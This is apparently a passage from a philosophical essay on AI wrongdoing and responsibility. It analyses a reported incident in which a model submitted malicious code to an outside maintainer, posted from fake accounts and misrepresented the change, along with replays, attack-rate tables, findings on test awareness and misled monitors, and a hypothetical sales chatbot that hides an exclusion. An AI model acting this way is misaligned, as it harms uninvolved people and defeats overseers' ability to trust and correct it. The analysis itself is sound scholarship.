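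In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise and submitted a change containing malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 posted messages that made the change look safe, called the problems an "honest mistake", and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted the change.

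Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but nobody had told it to stay off the internet or leave people alone either, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended, needed such instructions. In some runs the instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

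According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. But the institute had noted in its first report that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert rather than on any technical barrier.

### The replays

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the most serious case, starting just before the model submitted its code. When an agent's record of a long task becomes too long for the model to process, software replaces it with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, for example that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that an attack would affect real people. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet's responses, or asked it about the situation.

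After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, a newer model called Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

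In a second experiment, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the reasoning text the models wrote before acting, to find out why the models sometimes held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
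| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning described the results it received as fabricated. Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also mentioned much more often that the exercise might be a test of alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, but that the institute cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because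 they recognised a test.

### Whether possible damage is enough

Floridi and Sanders's 2001 definition covers actions that could damage a patient severely and unnecessarily, so the finding of no harm does not clear the model. A maintainer with less time or experience might have accepted the code, and people who later installed the software would then have run it. The only possible gain was the solution to an exercise. On this account, submitting the code was an evil action.

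Another incident shows why it is reasonable to count possible damage. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model also tried to get strangers to run its code in the AISI case, but there somebody read the code first. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic rated the two incidents as comparably serious, which would be hard to justify if only actual damage counted.

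But "could damage" covers too much unless we specify how likely the damage must be. Giving a capable model internet access with its filters off could also have damaged people severely. If UK AISI's decision to do so was not evil, that is because testing models has an important purpose and the risk seemed acceptable. UK AISI now says it should have reconsidered that risk sooner as models improved. So the definition again depends on a prior view of what justifies a risk.

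It also implies, oddly, that outputs that were evil in July were not evil in the October replays, because a program invented every response there and nothing the model wrote could reach anyone. Floridi and Sanders can accept this. In 2001 they called an agent evil only if it regularly performs evil actions, and a replay can be evidence of what a model would regularly do even if the replay contains no evil action. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to treat bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

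### A limit that nobody had set

Someone must choose the observables and the tolerance before a threshold function can give a verdict. If the only observable is the damage done, Mythos 5 scored zero and was a morally good agent. If the observable is the share of runs with an unsanctioned action, the model scored 9 out of 43, or 21 per cent, and was evil under any tolerance lower than that.

Floridi and Sanders expect people to agree on the tolerance beforehand, but it is hard to say who did so in this case. The institute had put some systems off limits but had made no rule about strangers on the internet. The maintainer had not agreed to anything. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. If those terms set the tolerance, Mythos 5 exceeded it, but so might someone who opened a second account to recommend their own harmless change.

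The tolerance matters even more when we compare models. In the 100 simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would pass with a tolerance of 2 per cent, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol would also pass if it were 10 per cent.

### The fake accounts

The fake accounts could help only if someone believed that independent people supported the change. Ward and colleagues test for intention by checking whether the model would have done the same if the outcome were going to happen anyway. If the maintainer had been certain to accept the change, the agent would have had no need to persuade them, but the researchers did not try that variation. The order of events still suggests intention, because after someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

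Ward's conditions require the listener to have a false belief, and this attempt failed to produce one. Artiga and Paternotte's definition does not depend on success in each case, since a firefly's flash has the function of misleading males even on a night when it fools none. But they had in mind signals with a history of selection, and Mythos 5 seems to have devised these accounts for a single task. It is simplest to call this attempted functional deception, which can still be wrong, as attempted fraud is.

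This verdict holds whether the model took the maintainer for a person or for a program playing one, which the institute could not establish. In either case, the user accounts could help only by passing for separate people.

The model's false statements about the maintainer are harder to classify. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for this. Most commonly, models saw a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was also an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the bad arguments supported continuing the attack. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every step, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. But another model judged that in 18 of the 25 runs, what Mythos 5 had seen since the start was evidence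 against this.

Anthropic found that automated monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the software-library incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. To be functionally deceptive, though, the reasoning would have to occur because it misleads monitors. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect instead that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. Anthropic's evidence gives little support to either explanation, since it found that biased reasoning did not become more common during training. For now, misleading the monitors looks more like a side effect of the reasoning, just as misinformation about leopards was a side effect of the monkeys' alarm call.

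### The standard account

The incident meets the last four of Johnson's five conditions for action at least as clearly as Moffatt's case does. Processes inside the model led it to submit code and write messages, and these reached a person who had to deal with them. Johnson would say the incident fails the first condition because the model did not intend to act. On her account, Mythos 5 did nothing wrong, and only the people who trained it or ran the test could have done wrong.

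This is harder to accept than it was for a chatbot that gave one false answer. The agent chose a target, tried several ways to reach it and answered objections, and we usually take such behaviour as a sign that someone has a plan. Johnson could reply that a chess program also changes its approach when its opponent blocks an attack, and that freedom is what matters in her account.

If she is wrong, and Mythos 5 does have beliefs and intentions, we could judge its conduct as we would a person's, and what it believed would matter a good deal. A security consultant who attacks a stranger's project, sincerely believing that the organisers of an exercise planted it, has done something wrong but may have an excuse. How good the excuse is depends on what he knew and whether he checked. If he had 16 notes in front of him explaining that the project belonged to an outsider, his excuse would be weak.

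Establishing that a model holds such a belief is difficult. In July, Anthropic said that in the earlier incidents Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic regretted using what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

### Giving the right answer and acting on it

The replays nearly tested responsiveness to reasons. The maintainer is a real person with no part in the exercise, which is about as good a reason to stop as there could be. The 16 clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers when the researchers asked about harm, but not how often it attacked.

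If moral considerations can't guide the model during a long task, no duty applies to it there, and it only malfunctioned. But one failure doesn't establish this, because having a duty requires a general capacity to follow it, not success on every occasion. People who cheat on their taxes can often explain what is wrong with tax fraud, and we still think they have a duty to pay. The model's answers show that it could pick out the facts that mattered, which makes its conduct look worse.

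Still, a model that can say what is right may not be able to act on it. When the researchers added the order not to attack, the number of runs with attacks fell from 25 to 3. The order came with another statement that the people were real outsiders, so it may not explain the whole change. But the model could hold back, and the instruction seems to have had far more effect than the reason for it. In that respect the model resembles Véliz's robot, which offers to carry the shopping because it has been told to. However, in Anthropic's replays of the software-library incident, Mythos 5 stopped once it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. It seems to be able to respond to the risk to real people, but to need far more evidence than it should. If so, its conduct in July was probably wrong on this account too, though the experiments were not designed to settle this.

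Neither of the newer models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, tried to deliver malicious code in the simulated exercises, but that is not enough to show that they respond to moral reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, which are not moral reasons. Opus 5.5's stated reasons were better, but if it behaves well only when it detects a test, it is like Semler's toddler, who shares his toys only to get more playtime.

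*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 32 per cent of transcripts for Opus 5, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for the later Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does. Without such an estimate, good conduct in a test is weak evidence that the model is responding to other people's interests.

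### Whether the model was dishonest

According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic responded to the incident in August by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In October, Anthropic wrote of "concerning behavior" and of unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Most of us would call a person who did the same severely dishonest, which is a moral judgement as well as a description of the conduct.

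That judgement is literally true of Mythos 5 only if the model believed that the accounts did not belong to separate people and that the code was not safe, and intended someone to think otherwise. On the interpretationist view of belief, there is good evidence of this, since the model had created the accounts itself and defended the code after a warning. Literal dishonesty also requires that Mythos 5 did not think it was dealing with a willing or imaginary participant, because a poker player who bluffs is not dishonest, and neither is an actor who lies to another character.

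Ward and colleagues' definition of belief implies that an agent would act differently on observing that its belief was false. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when its summary described the maintainer as a real outsider. If reading that summary counts as observing that the maintainer was real, the model did not believe, in Ward's sense, that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic found something similar in the software-library incident, where the model wrote several times in its reasoning that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

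That suggests that Mythos 5's conduct did not depend on whether the maintainer was real, which in a person we would call recklessness. It does not show that Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was real. Taken literally, "dishonest" is therefore probably too specific, because being reckless about whether you are lying to a real person is a different fault from knowing that you are.

If we leave open whether Mythos 5 has a mind, "dishonesty" can still mean that it produced false statements because they would mislead, and continued after people objected, when a great deal was at stake. We can also say that the model broke its developer's rules. In a passage that cheema quotes, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should act, advises that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". A model that followed this advice would have left the maintainer alone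 whatever it concluded about the simulation. But "dishonesty" usually also suggests a bad character that deserves contempt, and none of these findings supports that, so "attempted deception" would be more accurate.

### Same verdict, different reasons

The accounts differ more over the replays than over the incident itself.

| Account | The July incident | The same outputs in a replay |
|---|---|---|
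| Damage to a patient | Evil, because it could have damaged people | Not evil, because it could not |
| Threshold | Depends on the observables and tolerance | The same, unless the function measures effects on real people |
| Functional deception | Attempted deception | The same, though there is nobody to mislead |
| Standard account | No action, so no wrongdoing by the model | The same |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Probably wrong | Wrong on the evidence given to the model |

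The damage, functional deception and responsiveness accounts all count against what Mythos 5 did in July, but small changes to the case would make their verdicts differ. If the model had used fake accounts to promote code that was a real improvement, it would have deceived people but probably not caused severe damage. If it had submitted the malicious code openly and explained what it did, the code could still have damaged people, but the model would not have deceived anyone. If a simple script had done everything Mythos 5 did, its actions would be just as wrong under the damage account, but only a malfunction or the misuse of a tool under the responsiveness account.

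The standard account differs from the other three about the model, but the maintainer has a grievance under all four. Johnson could agree that nobody should have to fend off malicious code from invented strangers, but she would direct the complaint to Anthropic and the institute.

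## How responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and systems

When a machine harms someone, the victim can often complain to several parties, each of which can blame another. Suppose an insurer sells travel policies through a chatbot built on a language model that another company, the developer, trained. The insurer adapted the model and retrains it every week on conversations that ended in a sale. After a few months, the chatbot stops mentioning that the policy excludes existing heart conditions, because customers who learn of the exclusion often don't buy.

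Maria tells the chatbot that she had a heart operation last year and asks whether the policy would suit her. It replies that the policy covers emergency hospital treatment abroad up to £5 million, which is true. She buys the policy, has a heart attack in Spain and gets a bill for £40,000, which the insurer refuses to pay. The chatbot leaves out the exclusion because doing so misleads people into buying, which makes this functional deception. But nobody intended the deception. The developer had tested its model for honesty, and the insurer had checked a sample of conversations and found every sentence true.

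### From the algorithm to the customer

Fritz and colleagues accept that harm from a learning system can be hard to trace, and in Maria's case there are at least eight candidates for blame:

1. the algorithm, which came to leave out the exclusion
2. the researchers who devised the training method
3. the people who supplied and labelled the training data
4. the developer, which released the model and rents it out
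5. the engineers who adapted the model to sell insurance
6. the manager who chose sales as the measure of success
7. the insurer, which put the chatbot in front of customers and keeps the premiums
8. Maria, who used the chatbot and did not read the policy

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to divide responsibility among them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The software contained errors, the testing was inadequate, and people did too little about reports of accidents. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to patients' safety, that she tended to ignore them and missed the one that mattered. Perhaps none of these failings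 would have been fatal by itself.

### Matthias's gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a case in which there may be no fault to divide, and coined the term "responsibility gap" for it. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he thought that a learning machine may act in ways its manufacturer cannot foresee. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do. The argument has four steps:

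1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have some control over it and can foresee what it may do.
2. Neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns has enough control or foresight.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

It is hard to settle how much people must foresee to be responsible. Nobody at the insurer could have predicted that the chatbot would leave out information when it answered Maria on a particular Tuesday. But anyone who rewards a salesman only for closing deals can predict that he may start to leave out the bad news. A firework maker doesn't know which rocket will misfire but knows that some will, and we expect the maker to plan for that. The programmer who released an early computer worm could perhaps plead that hardly anyone had experience of such programs, but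 a company that trains a chatbot today by rewarding sales can't.

This shrinks the gap without closing it, because people may take every reasonable precaution against a known kind of failure and still miss an instance. The kind of gap also matters. *AUDITA* (2026) lists four that philosophers have distinguished. Roughly, a culpability gap means that nobody deserves blame, a moral accountability gap that nobody can explain their part in what happened, a public accountability gap that no institution gives the public an explanation, and an active responsibility gap that nobody takes on the job of preventing the harm. *AUDITA* proposes that AI agents should leave records that let an investigator work out later whose conduct caused the harm. In Maria's case, a log of the weekly retraining might show when and why the chatbot dropped the exclusion. That would give her an explanation, although it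 might also show that everyone had been careful.

### Critics of the gap

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls philosophers "fatalists" if they think nobody can close the responsibility gap, and "deflationists" if they think existing institutions can cope with it. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) notes that philosophers appeal to such gaps when they discuss governments and companies as well as machines.

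According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, some critics suspect that the supposed gaps are just accidents. When a careful driver skids on black ice, nobody is to blame, and we don't conclude that responsibility is missing. The paper argues that chatbots nevertheless create a more convincing gap. One good reason to agree is that Maria relied on a chatbot's answer to her question and can fairly ask who vouches for it, whereas a patch of ice doesn't assure anyone of anything.

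*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the problem is not new. If we keep looking for responsible individuals, it is the problem of many hands; the alternative is to accept that groups can be responsible as groups. The many-hands description fits the Therac-25 well. It fits Maria's case less well if all eight candidates really were careful, because then there is no careless individual to find. Group responsibility is easy to accept for the insurer, which already makes promises and pays claims as a company, but harder to accept for the insurer and the developer together, because they have no way to make joint decisions.

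*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a "mirage" that appears only when we credit machines with partial agency. It holds that a system either can be governed by norms or cannot, and that systems built to optimise a score cannot, so they bear no responsibility. On this view, human responsibility becomes more concentrated. But Matthias's argument does not require the machine to bear any responsibility. The gap he describes arises because people lack control and foresight, and they still lack both if the machine is not responsible.

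Responsibility is hardest to assign when a system has no operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that trades shares without anyone's confirmation, using bank accounts it controls. Some person or company must have set it up, and we can usually blame them for releasing it. If the person has died or the company has dissolved, there may be nobody left who can answer for it or switch it off. The same is true of an old landmine, which suggests that the problem comes more from abandoning dangerous things than from their ability to learn.

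### Whether artificial evil is only its maker's evil

Floridi and Sanders proposed artificial evil as a third category beside moral and natural evil. In 2001, they considered the objection that all artificial evil is really moral evil under a different name, because people make the machines and use them as a means. If that objection were right, there would be no gap in responsibility.

Their first reply is that we name an evil after its agent, not after whoever is responsible for it. For example, we speak of "natural" rather than "divine" evil even if God made the world. They admit that this reply is weak. Natural evil troubles religious believers because it might be God's doing, and artificial evil might be ours in the same way.

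Floridi and Sanders's better reply makes an exception for mere tools. If what a machine does depends directly on what people do, it is an extension of those people, and they are responsible for the evil it does. Pollution is one of their examples. But an autonomous program runs by its own rules once it is made, and Floridi and Sanders compare its makers to parents. We may blame parents for part of what their child does, but we do not normally pass a son's sins on to his father. They also say that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, were only indirectly responsible for its victory, because it had learned from large numbers of games and the programmers could not explain its play in chess terms. Similarly, someone who hands over a coin is hardly responsible for decisions another person makes by tossing it.

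The comparison with parents is doubtful because children grow up. When a grown man robs a bank, we excuse his parents because he has become responsible himself. On Floridi and Sanders's view, a program never becomes responsible, so if we excused its makers, nobody would be responsible. While children are too young to be responsible, we expect a good deal of their parents, who may have to pay for a broken window. Unlike parents, companies also choose the process by which a program learns, as the insurer did when it retrained its chatbot on sales, and they can rent out copies of the program.

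Floridi and Sanders offer a better comparison when they liken artificial agents to pets, which can do damage but, like programs, never become morally responsible for it. But this comparison counts against them, since we hold the owner responsible when a dog bites the postman. The coin example does not help much either. Jill, the doctor who cannot tell which of two drugs is the cure and which is lethal, would be reckless to choose between them by tossing a coin, and she could not defend herself by saying that she couldn't predict how it would land.

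So the exception for tools is too narrow. Maria's chatbot is autonomous in that nobody told it to drop the exclusion, but it learned to do whatever sold policies because the insurer had set it up to learn that. Floridi and Sanders are right about the more limited claim that a program can do harm out of all proportion to any fault in the people who made it. A small oversight by a decent engineer may mislead thousands of customers. Great harm therefore doesn't prove that anyone behaved very badly, but people may still have to answer for it.

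### Many harmless acts

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) instead assigns responsibility to the makers and users, whatever they intended. The paper develops what he calls distributed morality, in which local interactions among people, programs and organisations have large-scale good or evil effects, as if through an "invisible hand".

Morally neutral acts can combine to do harm, though he thinks ethics has usually assumed that the combination is neutral too. In overgrazing, each farmer who puts one more cow on the common does almost no harm, but together they ruin it. The same problem arises with intentions. If Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that either of them, or the pair, meant to cause *C*. Anyone who thinks responsibility requires intention must therefore conclude that nobody is responsible for *C*.

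Floridi avoids this conclusion by starting, as he and Sanders did in 2001, from what happens to the patient. He compares the possible approaches to an interest in the cook, the cooking or the cooked. His procedure runs as follows:

1. Identify the evil that the agents have jointly brought about.
2. Identify the network of agents who causally contributed to it.
3. Make each agent in the network equally and fully responsible, at least provisionally.
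4. Correct the outcome, for example through laws, codes of conduct or incentives.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

An agent that can show it took no part is no longer held responsible. If people know in advance that everyone will be held responsible, the evil may never occur, because they will restrain themselves and each other.

The third step resembles strict liability, the legal rule that makes some people pay for damage without proof of fault. Floridi also likens it to back propagation, the procedure by which engineers train artificial neural networks. This comparison does not support equal shares, because back propagation corrects each part of a network according to its effect on the error. Suppose a simple network computes *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its output should have been *t*. If we measure the error as ½(*y* − *t*)², training changes each weight *w*ᵢ in proportion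 to (*y* − *t*)*x*ᵢ. With inputs of 10 and 1, the first weight changes ten times as much as the second. In Maria's case, the same method would assign much more responsibility to the manager who chose the sales target than to someone who labelled a few pictures of cats for the original model.

Floridi's two examples are Dutch Supreme Court rulings. Dutch law allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held all three cyclists in a group fully responsible, not just the last to join, because each could easily have ended the violation. The law also allowed up to three boats to moor side by side on a river. In a 1931 case where a fourth boat had joined three others, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have had much more difficulty moving.

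These decisions are sensible, but they are poor examples of responsibility without fault, because in both the court looked at who could easily have prevented the breach. A cyclist who could drop back and doesn't has done something wrong, even if only slightly.

### Whether it is fair

Floridi accepts that it is sometimes unfair to hold people fully responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented. Some evils are tragic, he says, and people find themselves responsible through bad luck. In other cases, he thinks advance notice makes up for some of the unfairness, since the aim is to prevent evil and not to punish. He adds that we already blame prime ministers and chief executives for mistakes they knew nothing about, and that spreading responsibility more widely would be less crude.

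Advance notice helps only those who can act on it. Floridi concedes in a footnote that a successful executive is in a position to challenge an immoral policy, while a young employee may not be. The people who labelled the training data might know that they would be responsible for Maria's loss and still have no influence over the insurer's retraining. Floridi also worries that cautious people will withdraw while reckless ones carry on. As one remedy, he suggests matching responsibility to people's ability to avoid the outcome. This is an improvement, but it gives up equal shares and brings back much of the ordinary idea of fault.

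The procedure also includes too many agents. Maria contributed causally to her own loss by buying the policy, so the third step makes her fully responsible for it until someone overrides that assignment. The procedure may include the chatbot too, because Floridi requires only that agents interact, regulate themselves and learn, and he says that some artificial agents do. In 2004 he and Sanders said that machines could be accountable but not responsible, because responsibility required intentional states. By 2016 he was using "responsible" for whoever is the source of an outcome, and he added that such an agent is open to praise or blame.

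It seems better to share the duty to put things right without also sharing the blame. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people who take part in an unjust structure share a responsibility to change it, even if none of them is guilty of creating it. Everyone in the chain behind Maria's chatbot could have such a duty, and those with more power over the chatbot would have a greater one. Blame would depend on what each of them knew and did.

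### Designer, artefact and user

Johnson, who would judge designer, artefact and user together, holds the same people responsible, but for a different reason. In one example, a program searches the internet for vulnerable computers, puts a worm into each one and learns which techniques work best. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it does this. Johnson says this makes no difference, because the program learns as its designer programmed it to, and designer, program and user "acted as one".

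Johnson's argument is a good reply to Matthias, who treats ignorance of what a machine will do as a reason to excuse people. Johnson treats it as a risk they took when they released the machine. Her argument also handles Maria's case better. The user, in Johnson's sense, is whoever puts the machine to work for a purpose. Here that is mainly the insurer, although Maria, the patient, typed the questions.

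Grodzinsky and colleagues likewise hold the designer responsible even when an agent changes its own programming. This leaves open who the designer is. The developer trained the original model, but the insurer decided that it should keep learning and what it should learn from. For Grodzinsky and colleagues, the designer is the person who sets up what controls the agent and how it can change, so both companies should count as designers.

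| | Developer | Insurer | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless responsibility | Fully responsible unless it can show it was not involved | Fully responsible | Fully responsible if it counts as an agent |
| Johnson's triad | Answers for releasing something it did not fully understand | Answers for how it adapted and used it | Part of the action, but not an agent by itself |
| Grodzinsky and colleagues | Strongly responsible for the model, even after it changes | Strongly responsible for the retraining it designed | Does not relieve its designers by learning |

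All three accounts hold both companies responsible, but none of them determines how much responsibility each company bears. That depends on who could have prevented the harm, who knew of the danger and who had given Maria an assurance. *Agency and Architectural Limits* offers a useful division of responsibility, although its argument against the gap fails. It holds designers responsible for the architecture, deployers for the setting and the targets they impose, and operators for checking the results.

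On this basis, the insurer bears most of the responsibility. It chose the target, could read the conversations, invited Maria to rely on the answer and kept her premium. It was not enough to check that each sentence was true, because true statements can mislead. The developer's share depends on what it knew. If its tests had shown that training models on sales makes them obscure bad news, it should have warned the insurer. If it gave a clear warning that the insurer ignored, the developer may deserve no blame.

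The chatbot can bear much less responsibility. Its answer was morally wrong only if moral considerations can guide it; otherwise it malfunctioned. Either way, somebody should correct it or take it out of service, but it cannot compensate Maria, and there is no good reason to think it deserves blame.

If both companies really had done everything anyone could reasonably ask, there would be a gap in blame, but it wouldn't follow that Maria should pay the £40,000. The insurer could still owe her the money because it gave her the assurance.

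### Whether blaming a machine excuses people

Both Johnson and Fritz et al. fear that talk of machines as agents will draw attention away from the people behind them. The idea itself doesn't imply this, because blaming one party need not reduce the blame on another. If two burglars rob a house together, each is fully to blame. But people might still blame the humans less when they also blame the machine, and experiments can test whether they do.

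Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, analysed the answers of 513 people in the United States who had each read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot that makes its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether heavy rain diluted the fertiliser or a dry season left many people with serious health problems. The participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

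People judged the action wrong if Jarvis knew about the pollution and not wrong otherwise, and it made little difference whether Jarvis was a man, a firm or a robot. They also attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the man, even when they could have chosen the more cautious statement that it "had information". So people will call a machine's action wrong, as Floridi and Sanders would expect, but they seem to do so because they attribute something like a mind to it, not because they judge the action without considering minds.

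When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the man or the firm. They also blamed it less than when rain had prevented the harm, although worse outcomes usually bring more blame. Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation is that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, people do the opposite of scapegoating the machine. However, the effect was weak. The difference between harm and no harm was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047), and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer also did not ask how much blame the farming company deserved, so they could not tell whether blame had shifted to it.

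People sometimes blame a machine more than the person using it. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. Their average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. These ratings do not necessarily show scapegoating, because the user had asked for something innocent. We would probably also blame a human assistant who robbed a bank more than the employer who had asked him to raise some cash. The experiment would have needed a version with a human assistant to show that using a machine reduces the user's blame.

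Other results are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes a study in which people who read about moral violations by AI systems attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Experiments on automated driving have produced conflicting results on whether people blame the automated driver more or less than a human one. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, participants found fault with the human user in every scenario, often for not walking away or switching to another model, and some blamed the programmer for anything the machine did. People judging mistakes in AI-assisted lending have held the human decision maker more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was another person.

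These findings count against a simple version of the scapegoat objection, since many people who blame a machine also blame human beings. They count less against the worry about companies, because participants in an experiment learn who did what from a neutral description, whereas Maria sees only a chatbot, and the insurer writes the description if she complains.

### Diffused responsibility among AI agents

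Companies increasingly give a task to a team of AI agents instead of one, which adds candidates for responsibility. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found across 12 tasks that a team of models can behave less ethically than a single model, even though developers have trained each model to behave well.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. They suspected diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for when each witness to an emergency leaves it to the others to help. The paper defined this by behaviour, as an agent's failure in a team to prevent a harm it would prevent alone. The definition does not depend on whether the agents feel responsible.

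In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a reaction to infection that in this exercise was fatal if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. The agents could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of those cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. To stay within the budget, the program could treat only 14 people, and so would miss at least half of the cases.

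In one task, either a single agent wrote a program to detect sepsis, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a model's conduct on its own, or in a different team, was not enough to predict how safely a team would behave.

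Another model then read the agents' records to see whether any of them had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams with Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents did. Coders often kept to their own part even when they saw a problem elsewhere. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviors, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap in the sepsis task. In the news recommender task, it consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

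In the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for danger to patients. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not help either. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, was more effective, but the only reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a written statement of what safety required. The statement seemed to work by making the agents more cautious, since it did not make them test the program more often.

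Telling every coder that it is responsible is close to the third step of Floridi's procedure, and the result is some evidence against it, though not conclusive. Floridi wants the network to go through repeated corrections and relies on social pressure among agents that have something to lose, whereas these coders faced no penalty. All the models also came from one developer. Still, Floridi himself warned that a problem shared by everybody easily becomes nobody's responsibility, and this happened here even though every coder was told it was responsible.

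A safety lead is harder to appoint when the agents belong to different companies. As Anita Srinivasan (2026) points out, one company's agent now often passes parts of a task to agents that other companies built. The insurer's chatbot might sell the policy while another firm's agent checks Maria's medical history and a third firm's agent summarises the terms. In the experiments, the lead could change every agent's files because the files were all in one place. Unless the contracts between these firms give somebody similar authority, each agent could do its part properly and Maria would still not hear about the exclusion.

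## How the law finds fault without a guilty mind

If Maria sued the insurer, a judge could decide her claim without asking what the chatbot believed or whether anyone meant to mislead her. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"). Much of civil law, which settles who must compensate whom, does not. Judges therefore have long experience of assessing conduct without proof of intention, and philosophers who want to judge machines the same way might learn from them.

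### The bottle, the fog and the delivery van

Under strict liability, someone has to pay for damage even if they took every care. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) mentions a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A customer who loses an eye does not have to show that anyone at the bottling plant was careless. The rule is meant to share the risks of modern production fairly, so a court can order the company to pay without finding that it did anything wrong.

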